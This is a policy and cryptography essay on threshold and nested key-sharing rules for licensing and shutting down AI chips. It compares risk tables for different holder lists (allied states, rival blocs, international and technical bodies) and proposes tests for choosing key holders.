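Parties to a treaty may want a rule that requires each side's consent. *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, by Gustavus Simmons of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, describes schemes for actions that two nations have agreed to take only together. Each nation has its own control team, and neither team can substitute for the other. A team might consist of two people who must both act, as in the American practice for nuclear weapons. Refusing to launch a missile usually leaves everyone safe, whereas refusing to sign daily chip licences stops the chips.

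### Three blocs

A third bloc gives designers more choice. Suppose holders 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 form three blocs, and a valid signature needs at least two of the three holders in each bloc. This rule is called nested because each bloc has its own threshold inside a larger one. It requires at least six holders to sign, one fewer than a 7-of-9 rule.

If holders only ever defect as whole blocs, the two rules are equally safe, because under either one it takes all three blocs to forge a signature and only one to block it. If holders only defect separately, the nested rule can be defeated by fewer of them. Two holders from each bloc, six in all, can forge a signature, and two from the same bloc can block one, while a 7-of-9 rule takes seven to forge and three to block. However, if one holder in each bloc refuses, the other six can still sign under the nested rule, whereas any three refusals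 block a signature under the 7-of-9 rule.

The nested rule is most useful against an attacker who combines the two threats. An attacker who controls two whole blocs has six of the nine holders. Under a 7-of-9 rule, the attacker needs to bribe only one of the remaining three, whichever is easiest, while the nested rule requires bribing two of them.

In the last row of the table below, each bloc has a 5% risk of capture, and each holder in an uncaptured bloc has a separate 5% risk.

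| Threat | 7-of-9: forging | Nested: forging | 7-of-9: blocking | Nested: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blocs only | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Separate holders only | 0.00000003 | 0.0000004 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Both | 0.00115 | 0.00018 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

When both threats are present, the nested rule makes forging about six times less likely and blocking slightly more likely. Facing both seems the most realistic case for a key held by states, since a government can act with its allies at one time and have a corrupt official at another.

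The risk of blocking is still about one in six. A designer who finds that too high could instead require signatures from two holders in each of any two blocs. No bloc could then block alone, and with both threats present the risk of blocking would fall to 0.0093. The risk of forging would rise from 0.00018 to the same 0.0093, because two blocs could sign without the third. An ordinary 5-of-9 rule would have a risk of 0.012 for both blocking and forging.

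*Monotone Erasure Codes* (Bammert, Cimatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the payment network Stellar as a working example of nested rules, which follow a hierarchy where each organisation contains several smaller units. However, Stellar uses these rules to decide which transactions to accept, not to share one signing key.

### From a formula to key shares

Cryptographers turn a formula into key shares with a monotone span program, which Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1993. It is a table of numbers in which each row belongs to a holder. The dealer lists the secret followed by random numbers. Each row gives one share, which is a weighted sum of the listed numbers, using the row's entries as weights. A group can recover the secret if it can combine its rows into the row (1, 0, 0, …), which picks out the secret and cancels the random numbers.

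This example reuses the key 11 and the modulus 17 from the earlier one, with two blocs, A and B, of three holders each. The rule requires two holders from each bloc. The dealer's list is 11, 4, 3 and 6, where 11 is the key and the other three numbers are random.

| Holder | Row | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| A2 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| A3 | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
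| B1 | 1, −1, 0, 1 | 11 − 4 + 6 = 13 |
| B2 | 1, −1, 0, 2 | 11 − 4 + 12 = 19, which is 2 |
| B3 | 1, −1, 0, 3 | 11 − 4 + 18 = 25, which is 8 |

Holders A1 and A2 can compute 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. Holders B1 and B2 can compute 2 × 13 − 2 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. Adding 4 and 7 gives the key, 11. All three members of bloc A together learn only the 4, which fits every possible key equally well. Alpos proves that the same holds for any group outside the access structure, so these rules hide the key as completely as Shamir's scheme does.

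Recovering the key still takes only a weighted sum, so the holders can sign jointly as before, and the chip needs no information about blocs.

A holder gets one row and one share for each time they appear in the formula. In the nested rule for three blocs, each holder appears once, so the table has nine rows. In the rule "any five, or two from each organisation", each holder appears twice, so the table has 18. In Cachin's example, each of the 16 servers appears once by location and once by system, which gives a table of 32 rows and 22 columns. Simmons cites Benaloh's 1988 proof that, under certain rules, at least one holder needs a share longer than the secret.

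*Quantum secret sharing for general access structures* (Smith 1998) states that span programs are always at least as efficient as Benaloh and Leichter's method, and far more efficient for some rules. The difference hardly matters with nine holders and a rule short enough to state in one sentence.

Alpos measured the computing time on a machine with eight processors, leaving out network delays. The tests covered an ordinary majority threshold, first with Shamir's method and then as a span program, the two-organisation rule, and a rule that arranges the holders in a square and requires several complete rows and columns. Several results stand out:

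- Making or checking one partial signature took the same time under every rule.
- Combining the partial signatures took longer under the more complicated rules, because the program had to work out the weights. It still took much less time than checking the signatures one by one.
- Recovering a shared secret took up to twice as long with a span program as with Shamir's method, for the same threshold.
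- In a related scheme that lets holders check their shares against a dishonest dealer, checking one share was faster on average under complicated rules, because their tables contain many zeros.

Alpos and Cachin (2022) conclude that general rules come at "no or insignificant extra cost". That seems right for most uses, but their signing times are per share, and in their scheme a holder with two shares makes two partial signatures. At the 23,000 licences a second in Petrie's illustration, each participating holder with two shares would make 46,000 partial signatures a second. The weights depend only on which holders sign, so the program could store and reuse them.

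The tests used BLS, a type of signature whose partial results are easy to combine. Petrie's design uses ECDSA signatures, which would need extra exchanges between the holders. Alpos did not measure those exchanges. The scheme also relies on a trusted dealer. Alpos explains how the holders could create the key jointly, but leaves the full description to future work.

### Resharing when loyalties change

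A rule that fits the alliances of 2026 may not fit those of 2031, when the chips could still be running. The holders can then reshare the key among a new group, possibly under a different rule. Cachin (2004), in *Distributing Trust on the Internet*, points out that protocols for refreshing shares can also redistribute a key in this way.

Return to the 2-of-3 example, in which the key is 11 and the old shares are 16, 4 and 9. Holders 1 and 2 want to pass the key to three new holders:

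1. Holder 1 treats the share 16 as a secret and splits it with a random slope of 2. The new holders receive 18, 20 and 22, which are 1, 3 and 5 modulo 17.
2. Holder 2 splits the share 4 with a random slope of 1. The new holders receive 5, 6 and 7.
3. The key is twice the first old share minus the second, so each new holder doubles the first number and subtracts the second. The new shares are 14, 0 and 3.

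The first two new holders can check the result: 2 × 14 − 0 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. Nobody had to compute the key to create the new shares, and the chips need no change. Old and new shares do not work together. Combining the first old share with the second new one gives 2 × 16 − 0 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17, the wrong key. If the new holders were to adopt a nested rule, the old holders would split their shares using that rule's table instead of a line.

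Resharing needs the cooperation of a group that could sign under the old rule, so anyone who can block a signature can also block a resharing. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the other five holders can exclude a hostile bloc of four. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a bloc of three can prevent its own removal, and under the nested rule two members of a bloc can also do this.

Because old shares keep working, former holders can still help sign if the people who kept their old shares include a group that the old rule allowed to sign. With a 5-of-9 key, four former holders would need an old share from at least one person who stayed, while five could sign on their own. Removing holders one at a time does not prevent this, because five people who left over several years could each have kept a share from the first round. An HSM that erases old shares and never exports them would reduce the risk if its maker is honest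 and the holder made no secret backup.

Simmons faced the same problem with missiles. A commander might give the officers at a missile battery the power to launch during an alert and want to withdraw it afterwards. If the officers keep their shares, the commander regains full control only when the code that the missile responds to changes, even if nobody used the power. Simmons suggested that the code could change automatically, say once a day, or that the missile's controller could store a list of codes and move to the next one when it received a recall order. With the stored list, the controller would also produce a number that the commander could use to verify that the recall had taken effect.

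A chip could contain several public keys and switch to the next one when it receives a signed order. But an owner working with the former holders would not pass on the order. Switching at fixed dates would avoid this, though the chip would need a clock that the owner could not stop or set back.

### If the designer names the wrong blocs

The main objection to these rules is that they protect only against the blocs their designers had in mind. Suppose that the three blocs in the nested rule are alliances, and that one vendor supplies the HSMs of two holders in each. A flaw in those HSMs corrupts six holders, which is enough for a forgery under the nested rule. Under a 7-of-9 rule the attacker would need a seventh. If the flaw has a 1% chance of occurring and each of the other three holders has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the probability of forgery by this route is 0.01 under the nested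 rule and 0.0014 under the 7-of-9 rule, which ignores the alliances.

A k-of-n rule is not neutral either, since it ignores everything the designer knows about ties between the holders. Whether a more detailed rule is worth the risk depends on how confident the designer is about the blocs. A long-standing military alliance is a fairly safe guess at a bloc, much safer than a grouping based on a few years of UN votes.

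Designers can limit the damage from a wrong guess about the blocs, such as a missed tie between holders, by requiring seven signatures in total as well as two from each bloc. The vendor's six customers could then no longer forge without help. If both whole blocs and separate holders can be captured, the risk of forging would stay at about 0.00018, and the risk of blocking would rise only from 0.161 to 0.163.

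A formula can also cover several known ties at once, as Cachin's does for locations and operating systems. A chip key might require two holders from each alliance and signers who use at least three vendors. But every added condition gives someone another way to block signing, and no condition can account for a tie the designers don't know about, such as the CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG. If they discover such a tie later, they can correct the rule by resharing the key, unless the bloc that benefits from the mistake can refuse.

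## Choosing holders for AI chip keys

A rule that balances three blocs still needs nine key holders, and published designs for AI chips suggest very few candidates. Petrie wants "multiple independent parties" to guard the off-switch key but sets no test of independence, so either nine allied governments or nine rival ones could claim to qualify.

### Who would sign new rules

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for who should hold the keys. In its design, a guarantee processor sealed in with each AI chip enforces a set of rules, such as a limit on the computing power used for one AI model. The key holders, called approvers, would be a few major states or groups of states. Each approver signs with its own key, as in a multisignature, and the factory puts the matching public keys in the guarantee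 processor.

Their basic arrangement has three parts:

- Every approver must sign new rules.
- Each set of rules expires after a period that it specifies, for example three months. The chip then locks unless it has received newer rules or an extension.
- A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules.

Requiring unanimity stops one group of states from writing rules that serve its own political goals, but it lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers gives more protection against abuse, but it also slows agreement and tends to bring in someone even more willing to take risks.

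The expiry date forces owners to install new rules. But because every approver must sign each update, any one of them could lock every chip by refusing to sign the next one. Aarne and Petrie are most worried about an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. If it refused to sign, its own chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped. They added extensions to prevent this.

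It is hard to choose how many approvers should be able to grant an extension, even when there are only three.

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules | 3 | 1 |
| Extension by a majority | 2 | 2 |
| Extension by any one approver | 1 | 3 |

If an extension requires a majority, two of the three can collude against the third by refusing to extend the rules until it accepts their demands. Their own chips would lock too, so the threat works best for states that depend less on AI or have a way around the lock.

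If one signature is enough, no approver can extract concessions by refusing to sign, but an approver can cheat by publicly signing stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for use in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that stricter rules exist. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which rules they are running, though a state could claim that the chips running the old rules had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver's key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

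Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote among many states, some with more votes than others. They expect major states to resist it. The others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps to make that state share its technology. A major state would therefore demand enough votes to block new rules. (They put this at n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1.)

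Giving a state several representatives who could vote differently would not help much, because the state would probably make them vote as a bloc. If so, a list of nine holders with three from one government has at most seven independent members.

Smaller states could act together as one approver, which would give them a reason to join. They would have little else to bargain with. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries.

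### When one signature keeps a chip running

Operating licences allow a wider choice of rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes licences that need signatures from all or most of a set of governments, and others that need only one. Aarne and Petrie recommend considering the second kind as a protection against abuse. If any one major state's signature keeps a chip running, the chip can be switched off only if all of those states refuse to sign.

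This is a 1-of-n rule, and it changes the effect of ties between holders. The table compares it with unanimity for five states, each with a 5% annual risk of signing wrongly and a 5% risk of refusing wrongly. The allied states always act together.

| Rule | Independent: forging | Independent: blocking | Allied: forging | Allied: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.226 | 0.0000003 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
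| All five | 0.0000003 | 0.226 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the any-one rule, an alliance makes a wrongful licence less likely, because an applicant in effect has one government to try to persuade instead of five, but it makes a wrongful shutdown 160,000 times more likely. Five allies who fear the same rival could all refuse it a licence, while a single unaligned key holder could keep the rival's chips running. A designer who uses this rule to prevent abuse should look for states that disagree about whom to shut down.

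The same rule means the key cannot restrain the holders, since each can license its own chips and those of its allies. The key could stop a terrorist group or a smuggler with no government behind it, but could not enforce a treaty in which the signing states limit their own AI development.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, suggests that requiring approval from all or a majority of governments could reduce any single party's power to switch chips off. A majority requirement would do that, but if every government must sign, any one of them can switch chips off by refusing. The earlier *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is clearer about this problem. It describes a scheme in which a large training run would start only once all parties had signed, compares it to the locks on nuclear weapons, and cautions that this could concentrate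 enormous power in every party with a veto.

### What the 2026 surveys leave open

Ansari rates 20 kinds of hardware mechanism for feasibility. Joint cryptographic control of training runs is the only one rated speculative in every form. It has no prototype, and Ansari lists several unsolved problems, including how to select the signers, how to manage their keys and what to do when a signer does not respond. Ansari considers the main objection to remote shutdown political, because many states would not accept chips that gave one foreign authority such leverage over them. Nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing that authority.

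*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include licences built into chip firmware. Six have at least one of these. All three measures need someone with the authority to approve or refuse, but the survey covers only technical mechanisms, not institutions, law or sovereignty.

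*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for letting communities govern AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence signing key as the governing authority. It calls the choice of key holder "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail". The paper names three candidates (a threshold among stakeholders' representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent) but does not choose one. In its design, the hardware has a maximum computing budget that no licence can exceed, which limits what a forger could gain. That protection would disappear if the same holders could also sign a change to the maximum.

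### Security processors from rival makers

Rival holders would also have to trust the device that checks their signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each design and build a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one processor would then not be enough to bypass the rules. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed the two blocs would not collude.

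This is in effect a 2-of-2 rule in hardware. Both makers would have to cheat to let a forbidden computation through, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong answer. The design therefore suits states that fear secret cheating more than sabotage.

The two processors would still need a casing that both sides trusted, because otherwise someone could tamper with the circuit that compares the processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie propose several nested casings from different blocs. They think the extra cost would be acceptable if, for example, it raised spending on security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

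They also describe a cheaper exchange, in which each bloc builds the casings for the other's chips and so has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. They advise against exchanging guarantee processors this way, because a bloc that built the only one in its rival's chips could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to shut the chips down.

### Three possible lists of nine

Three invented lists show how much the choice of holders matters.

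The first has nine NATO members: the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Poland.

The second has three states from each of three blocs: the United States, Britain and Japan; China, Russia and Belarus; and India, Brazil and Indonesia.

The third list mixes three kinds of holder:

- **States:** the United States, China and India.
- **International bodies:** the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).
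- **Technical organisations:** ICANN, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions.

The table maps their common causes by the method described earlier. The HSM vendors and information sources are assumptions.

| Tie | Nine allies | Three rival blocs | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | One, with all nine | Three, with three each | None |
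| Legal authority | EU sanctions law binds five | None reaches beyond one bloc | US law binds three: the government, ICANN and the Linux Foundation |
| HSM vendor | One supplies five, another four | Each bloc has its own | One supplies the six that are not states |
| Information | All nine share intelligence | Each bloc has its own | The six that are not states use one chip register |

Suppose licences need five signatures and rule changes need seven. Each bloc, and each holder outside a bloc, has a 5% annual risk of acting against the rules. The three holders under US law count as a bloc. Each shared vendor or information source has a 1% risk, and EU sanctions law has a 5% risk of wrongly stopping the five holders it covers from signing. All these risks are independent.

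The holders shut chips down by refusing to renew licences, so a wrongful shutdown is as likely as a blocked licence. A justified shutdown fails if five holders wrongly keep signing, which is as likely as a forged licence.

| List | Licence forged, or justified shutdown fails | Licence blocked, or wrongful shutdown | Rule change forged | Rule change blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine allies | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.060 | 0.124 |
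| Three rival blocs | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0003 | 0.193 |
| Mixed list | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.0028 | 0.071 |

The rivals do best on licences and worst on getting new rules approved. The allies do poorly on almost everything, but the calculation leaves out speed and assumes the same 5% risk for every bloc, which understates the allies' performance in some ways and overstates it in others.

### The case for allies

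Allied governments already have secure communications, liaison staff and procedures for vetting officials. They could probably agree on an emergency shutdown within hours, and the chips would stop when their current licences ran out. They could also change the rules faster than rival governments could, though shared interests do not guarantee speed. The Five Eyes countries took almost four years to reach the same position on Huawei.

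Allies are also better placed to get the key into the chips. The main companies in the AI chip supply chain are mostly in countries allied with the United States, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They want access to large-scale computing to depend on common rules "agreed by democratic nations". Supporters of an allied list can argue that a government answerable to courts and voters is less likely to misuse its signature, whatever alliance it belongs to.

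However, better protection of the keys would not remove much of the risk. Halving the risks from the allies' vendors and shared intelligence would reduce the probability of forging a licence only from 0.069 to 0.059. Most of the risk comes from the allies wanting the same thing, and a higher threshold barely reduces it. If sanctions forbid the five EU members to sign, they can also block a licence without the other four allies. EU governments adopt sanctions unanimously, so each of the five could have objected beforehand, but none could lawfully ignore the sanctions once they were in force.

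The 5% figure understates the risk to outsiders. The allies are unlikely to shut down one another's chips, but in a crisis they might well refuse a rival's licence and believe that the rules allowed it. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that central control of AI chips could give governments too much power and increase the damage from an attack. A rival that saw nine allies on the list of key holders would have good reason to build or smuggle chips that the key does not control.

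A list of allied holders therefore suits a limited purpose, such as disabling stolen chips or enforcing the allies' own export controls. The nine signatures then mainly protect against key theft and mistakes at one agency. The arrangement should not be presented as international control.

### The case for rivals

With the second list, a licence or a shutdown requires two of the three rival blocs, and a rule change requires all three. Each bloc also has a reason to examine the others' equipment and question their evidence. A forged rule change is about 200 times less likely than with nine allied holders.

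The third bloc is the weak point because India, Brazil and Indonesia have no alliance with one another, and all three belong to the BRICS group along with China and Russia. If the second and third blocs acted together, they would have six signatures, and the probability of forging a licence would rise from 0.014 to at least 0.05. The blocs would also find it hard to avoid every common source of information. If all nine holders relied on one chip register with a 1% risk, the probability would rise from 0.014 to 0.023.

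Rivals might also refuse much more often than allies. If each bloc had a 20% chance a year of wrongly refusing, the probability would be 0.104 that two of them blocked a licence, nearly as high as for the allies, and 0.488 that at least one blocked a rule change. Routine renewals could still be quick, because automated signers would handle them under a policy agreed in advance. New rules could take months of negotiation, and the holders might still fail to agree.

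Aarne and Petrie's extensions would reduce the damage from such a deadlock, since the chips could keep running under the old rules. But the old rules might have known security flaws, and a bloc that had learned to exploit one could veto the fix. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a permanent set of basic rules under which a chip could still run small computations or approved models after its current rules expired. They consider this too difficult for early versions, and a flaw in the basic rules might be impossible to fix without the owners' cooperation.

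Some people might welcome the veto. Aarne and Petrie mention the view that AI development affects everyone so much that it should need every major party's consent. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips for AI research, and not to those already running hospitals or power grids.

Rivals would also need a reason to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model two sides that can keep to it or secretly break it to win an AI race. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. Breaking it pays if

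V × (1 − C) × W > 1,

where V is the value of winning, C is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and C is 10%, a side needs a 74% chance of winning before it gains by cheating. If V is 2, 56% is enough. Nobody knows how highly a government would value winning, so this gives only weak grounds for confidence.

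The same analysis leads Aarne and Petrie to doubt whether rivals should put enforcement into chips at all. A state that secretly defeats the enforcement may gain a long lead while its rivals' chips are still locked, whereas under an agreement that relies only on checking what others do, a state that detects cheating can respond at once. They think agreements based on checking would probably be more stable, if the checks work.

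### International and technical bodies

The mixed list includes no alliance, and its holders have less to gain from an AI race than major powers do. Its risks in the table are moderate for every decision. But the six non-state holders have no intelligence services or chip inspectors of their own, so they would probably buy the same certified HSM and trust the same register. Sharing the HSM and the register accounts for more than 90% of the probability that a licence is forged. Equipping three of the six differently would help far more than adding another neutral organisation.

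The holders also differ in legal status. Agreements with their host countries give the IAEA, the OPCW and the ITU immunity from local courts. ICANN and the Linux Foundation are American non-profits without such immunity, and RIPE NCC is an association under Dutch law. Under the 7-of-9 rule, an order that bound the US government, ICANN and the Linux Foundation would be enough to block a rule change.

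Immunity does not protect an organisation's budget. The United States and China are the two largest contributors to the regular budgets of the IAEA and the OPCW, and either could threaten to withhold payment over a signature. If the United States obtained the IAEA's signature this way, it would have four of the five signatures needed to forge a licence.

These bodies would also have to decide faster than they usually do. The IAEA's board normally meets about five times a year, so it would have to let the director general or an automated system sign in its name. The holder would then be one official or system, and the board's varied membership would offer little protection when it signs. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with its members' consent and has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely. A chip key would give it a much more coercive role than states accepted when they joined.

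International bodies seem most useful for keeping chips running when states disagree. In a treaty between rivals, the blocs could keep their vetoes over new rules, while a majority of the three international bodies could extend the existing rules for a month or two. States would have less reason to pressure the bodies, because the bodies could not impose anything new.

### How quickly a shutdown should work

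The length of a licence limits how quickly chips can be shut down, whoever holds the key. If the key holders stop signing daily licences, the last chips stop within about a day. With three-month licences, some chips could keep running for almost three months. Petrie and Aarne describe the same delay for rule changes. A licence can require a minimum version of the rules, but an owner can put off the update until the current licence expires.

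*Resourced Authority* recommends a pause and a review with due process instead of an instant kill switch, partly because an instant switch would attract manipulation. The delay matters more when the key holders are allies who might rush to shut down a rival's chips, since holders who are rivals will argue before acting anyway. But the holders should not count on a review if a dangerous AI system is already running.

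Cutting the power can be a faster way to stop chips than using the key. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored data centre can cut the power to all its chips from one place. A joint shutdown matters most when chips are hidden or the host government refuses to act. Designers can therefore choose licences long enough to last through a week's dispute between holders, provided that known data centres have another way to stop their chips quickly.

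### Tests for candidates

These tests would catch most of the problems in the three lists:

1. **Who can give the candidate orders?** Designers should group candidates that the same party can appoint, dismiss, finance or legally command. Three representatives of one state count as one holder with three signatures.
2. **What can each group do alone?** They should compare its size with the numbers needed to forge and to block each kind of decision. On the second list, each bloc can veto a rule change. A treaty should either grant that veto openly or remove it.
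3. **Has the candidate ever refused at a cost?** New Zealand's refusal to admit American warships in 1985 is good evidence. A technical organisation should be able to point to a decision against its host government or largest funder.
4. **Would the candidate accept this list if its own chips needed the licence?** Aarne and Petrie think states might accept majority control if none could be sure of not being outvoted. They are unlikely to accept it if everyone can already predict whose chips the majority would switch off.
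5. **Does the candidate answer in time?** The holders should rehearse with test requests, including one they ought to refuse, and with one holder deliberately silent. If five correct answers take four days to arrive, daily licences are too short.

Candidates should disclose their main funders, their legal status in the host country, and any agreement to consult another holder before signing. They should also disclose who makes their hardware security module and its components, where they get their information about chips, and which contractors can use their key to sign, and when each contractor's permission ends. Governments will not publish all of this, but they could show it to the other holders in confidence. Holders should update their disclosures every year and whenever a government, owner or supplier changes.

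After that, the most useful disclosure is a record of what each holder signed and refused to sign. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a signed update proves who approved it. Proving that a holder did not sign something is much harder, and would probably take evidence from every device that contains its private key. Each holder should therefore declare how many of these devices exist and let the others inspect them. A holder with an undeclared copy of its key could sign a secret extension that never appears in the record.
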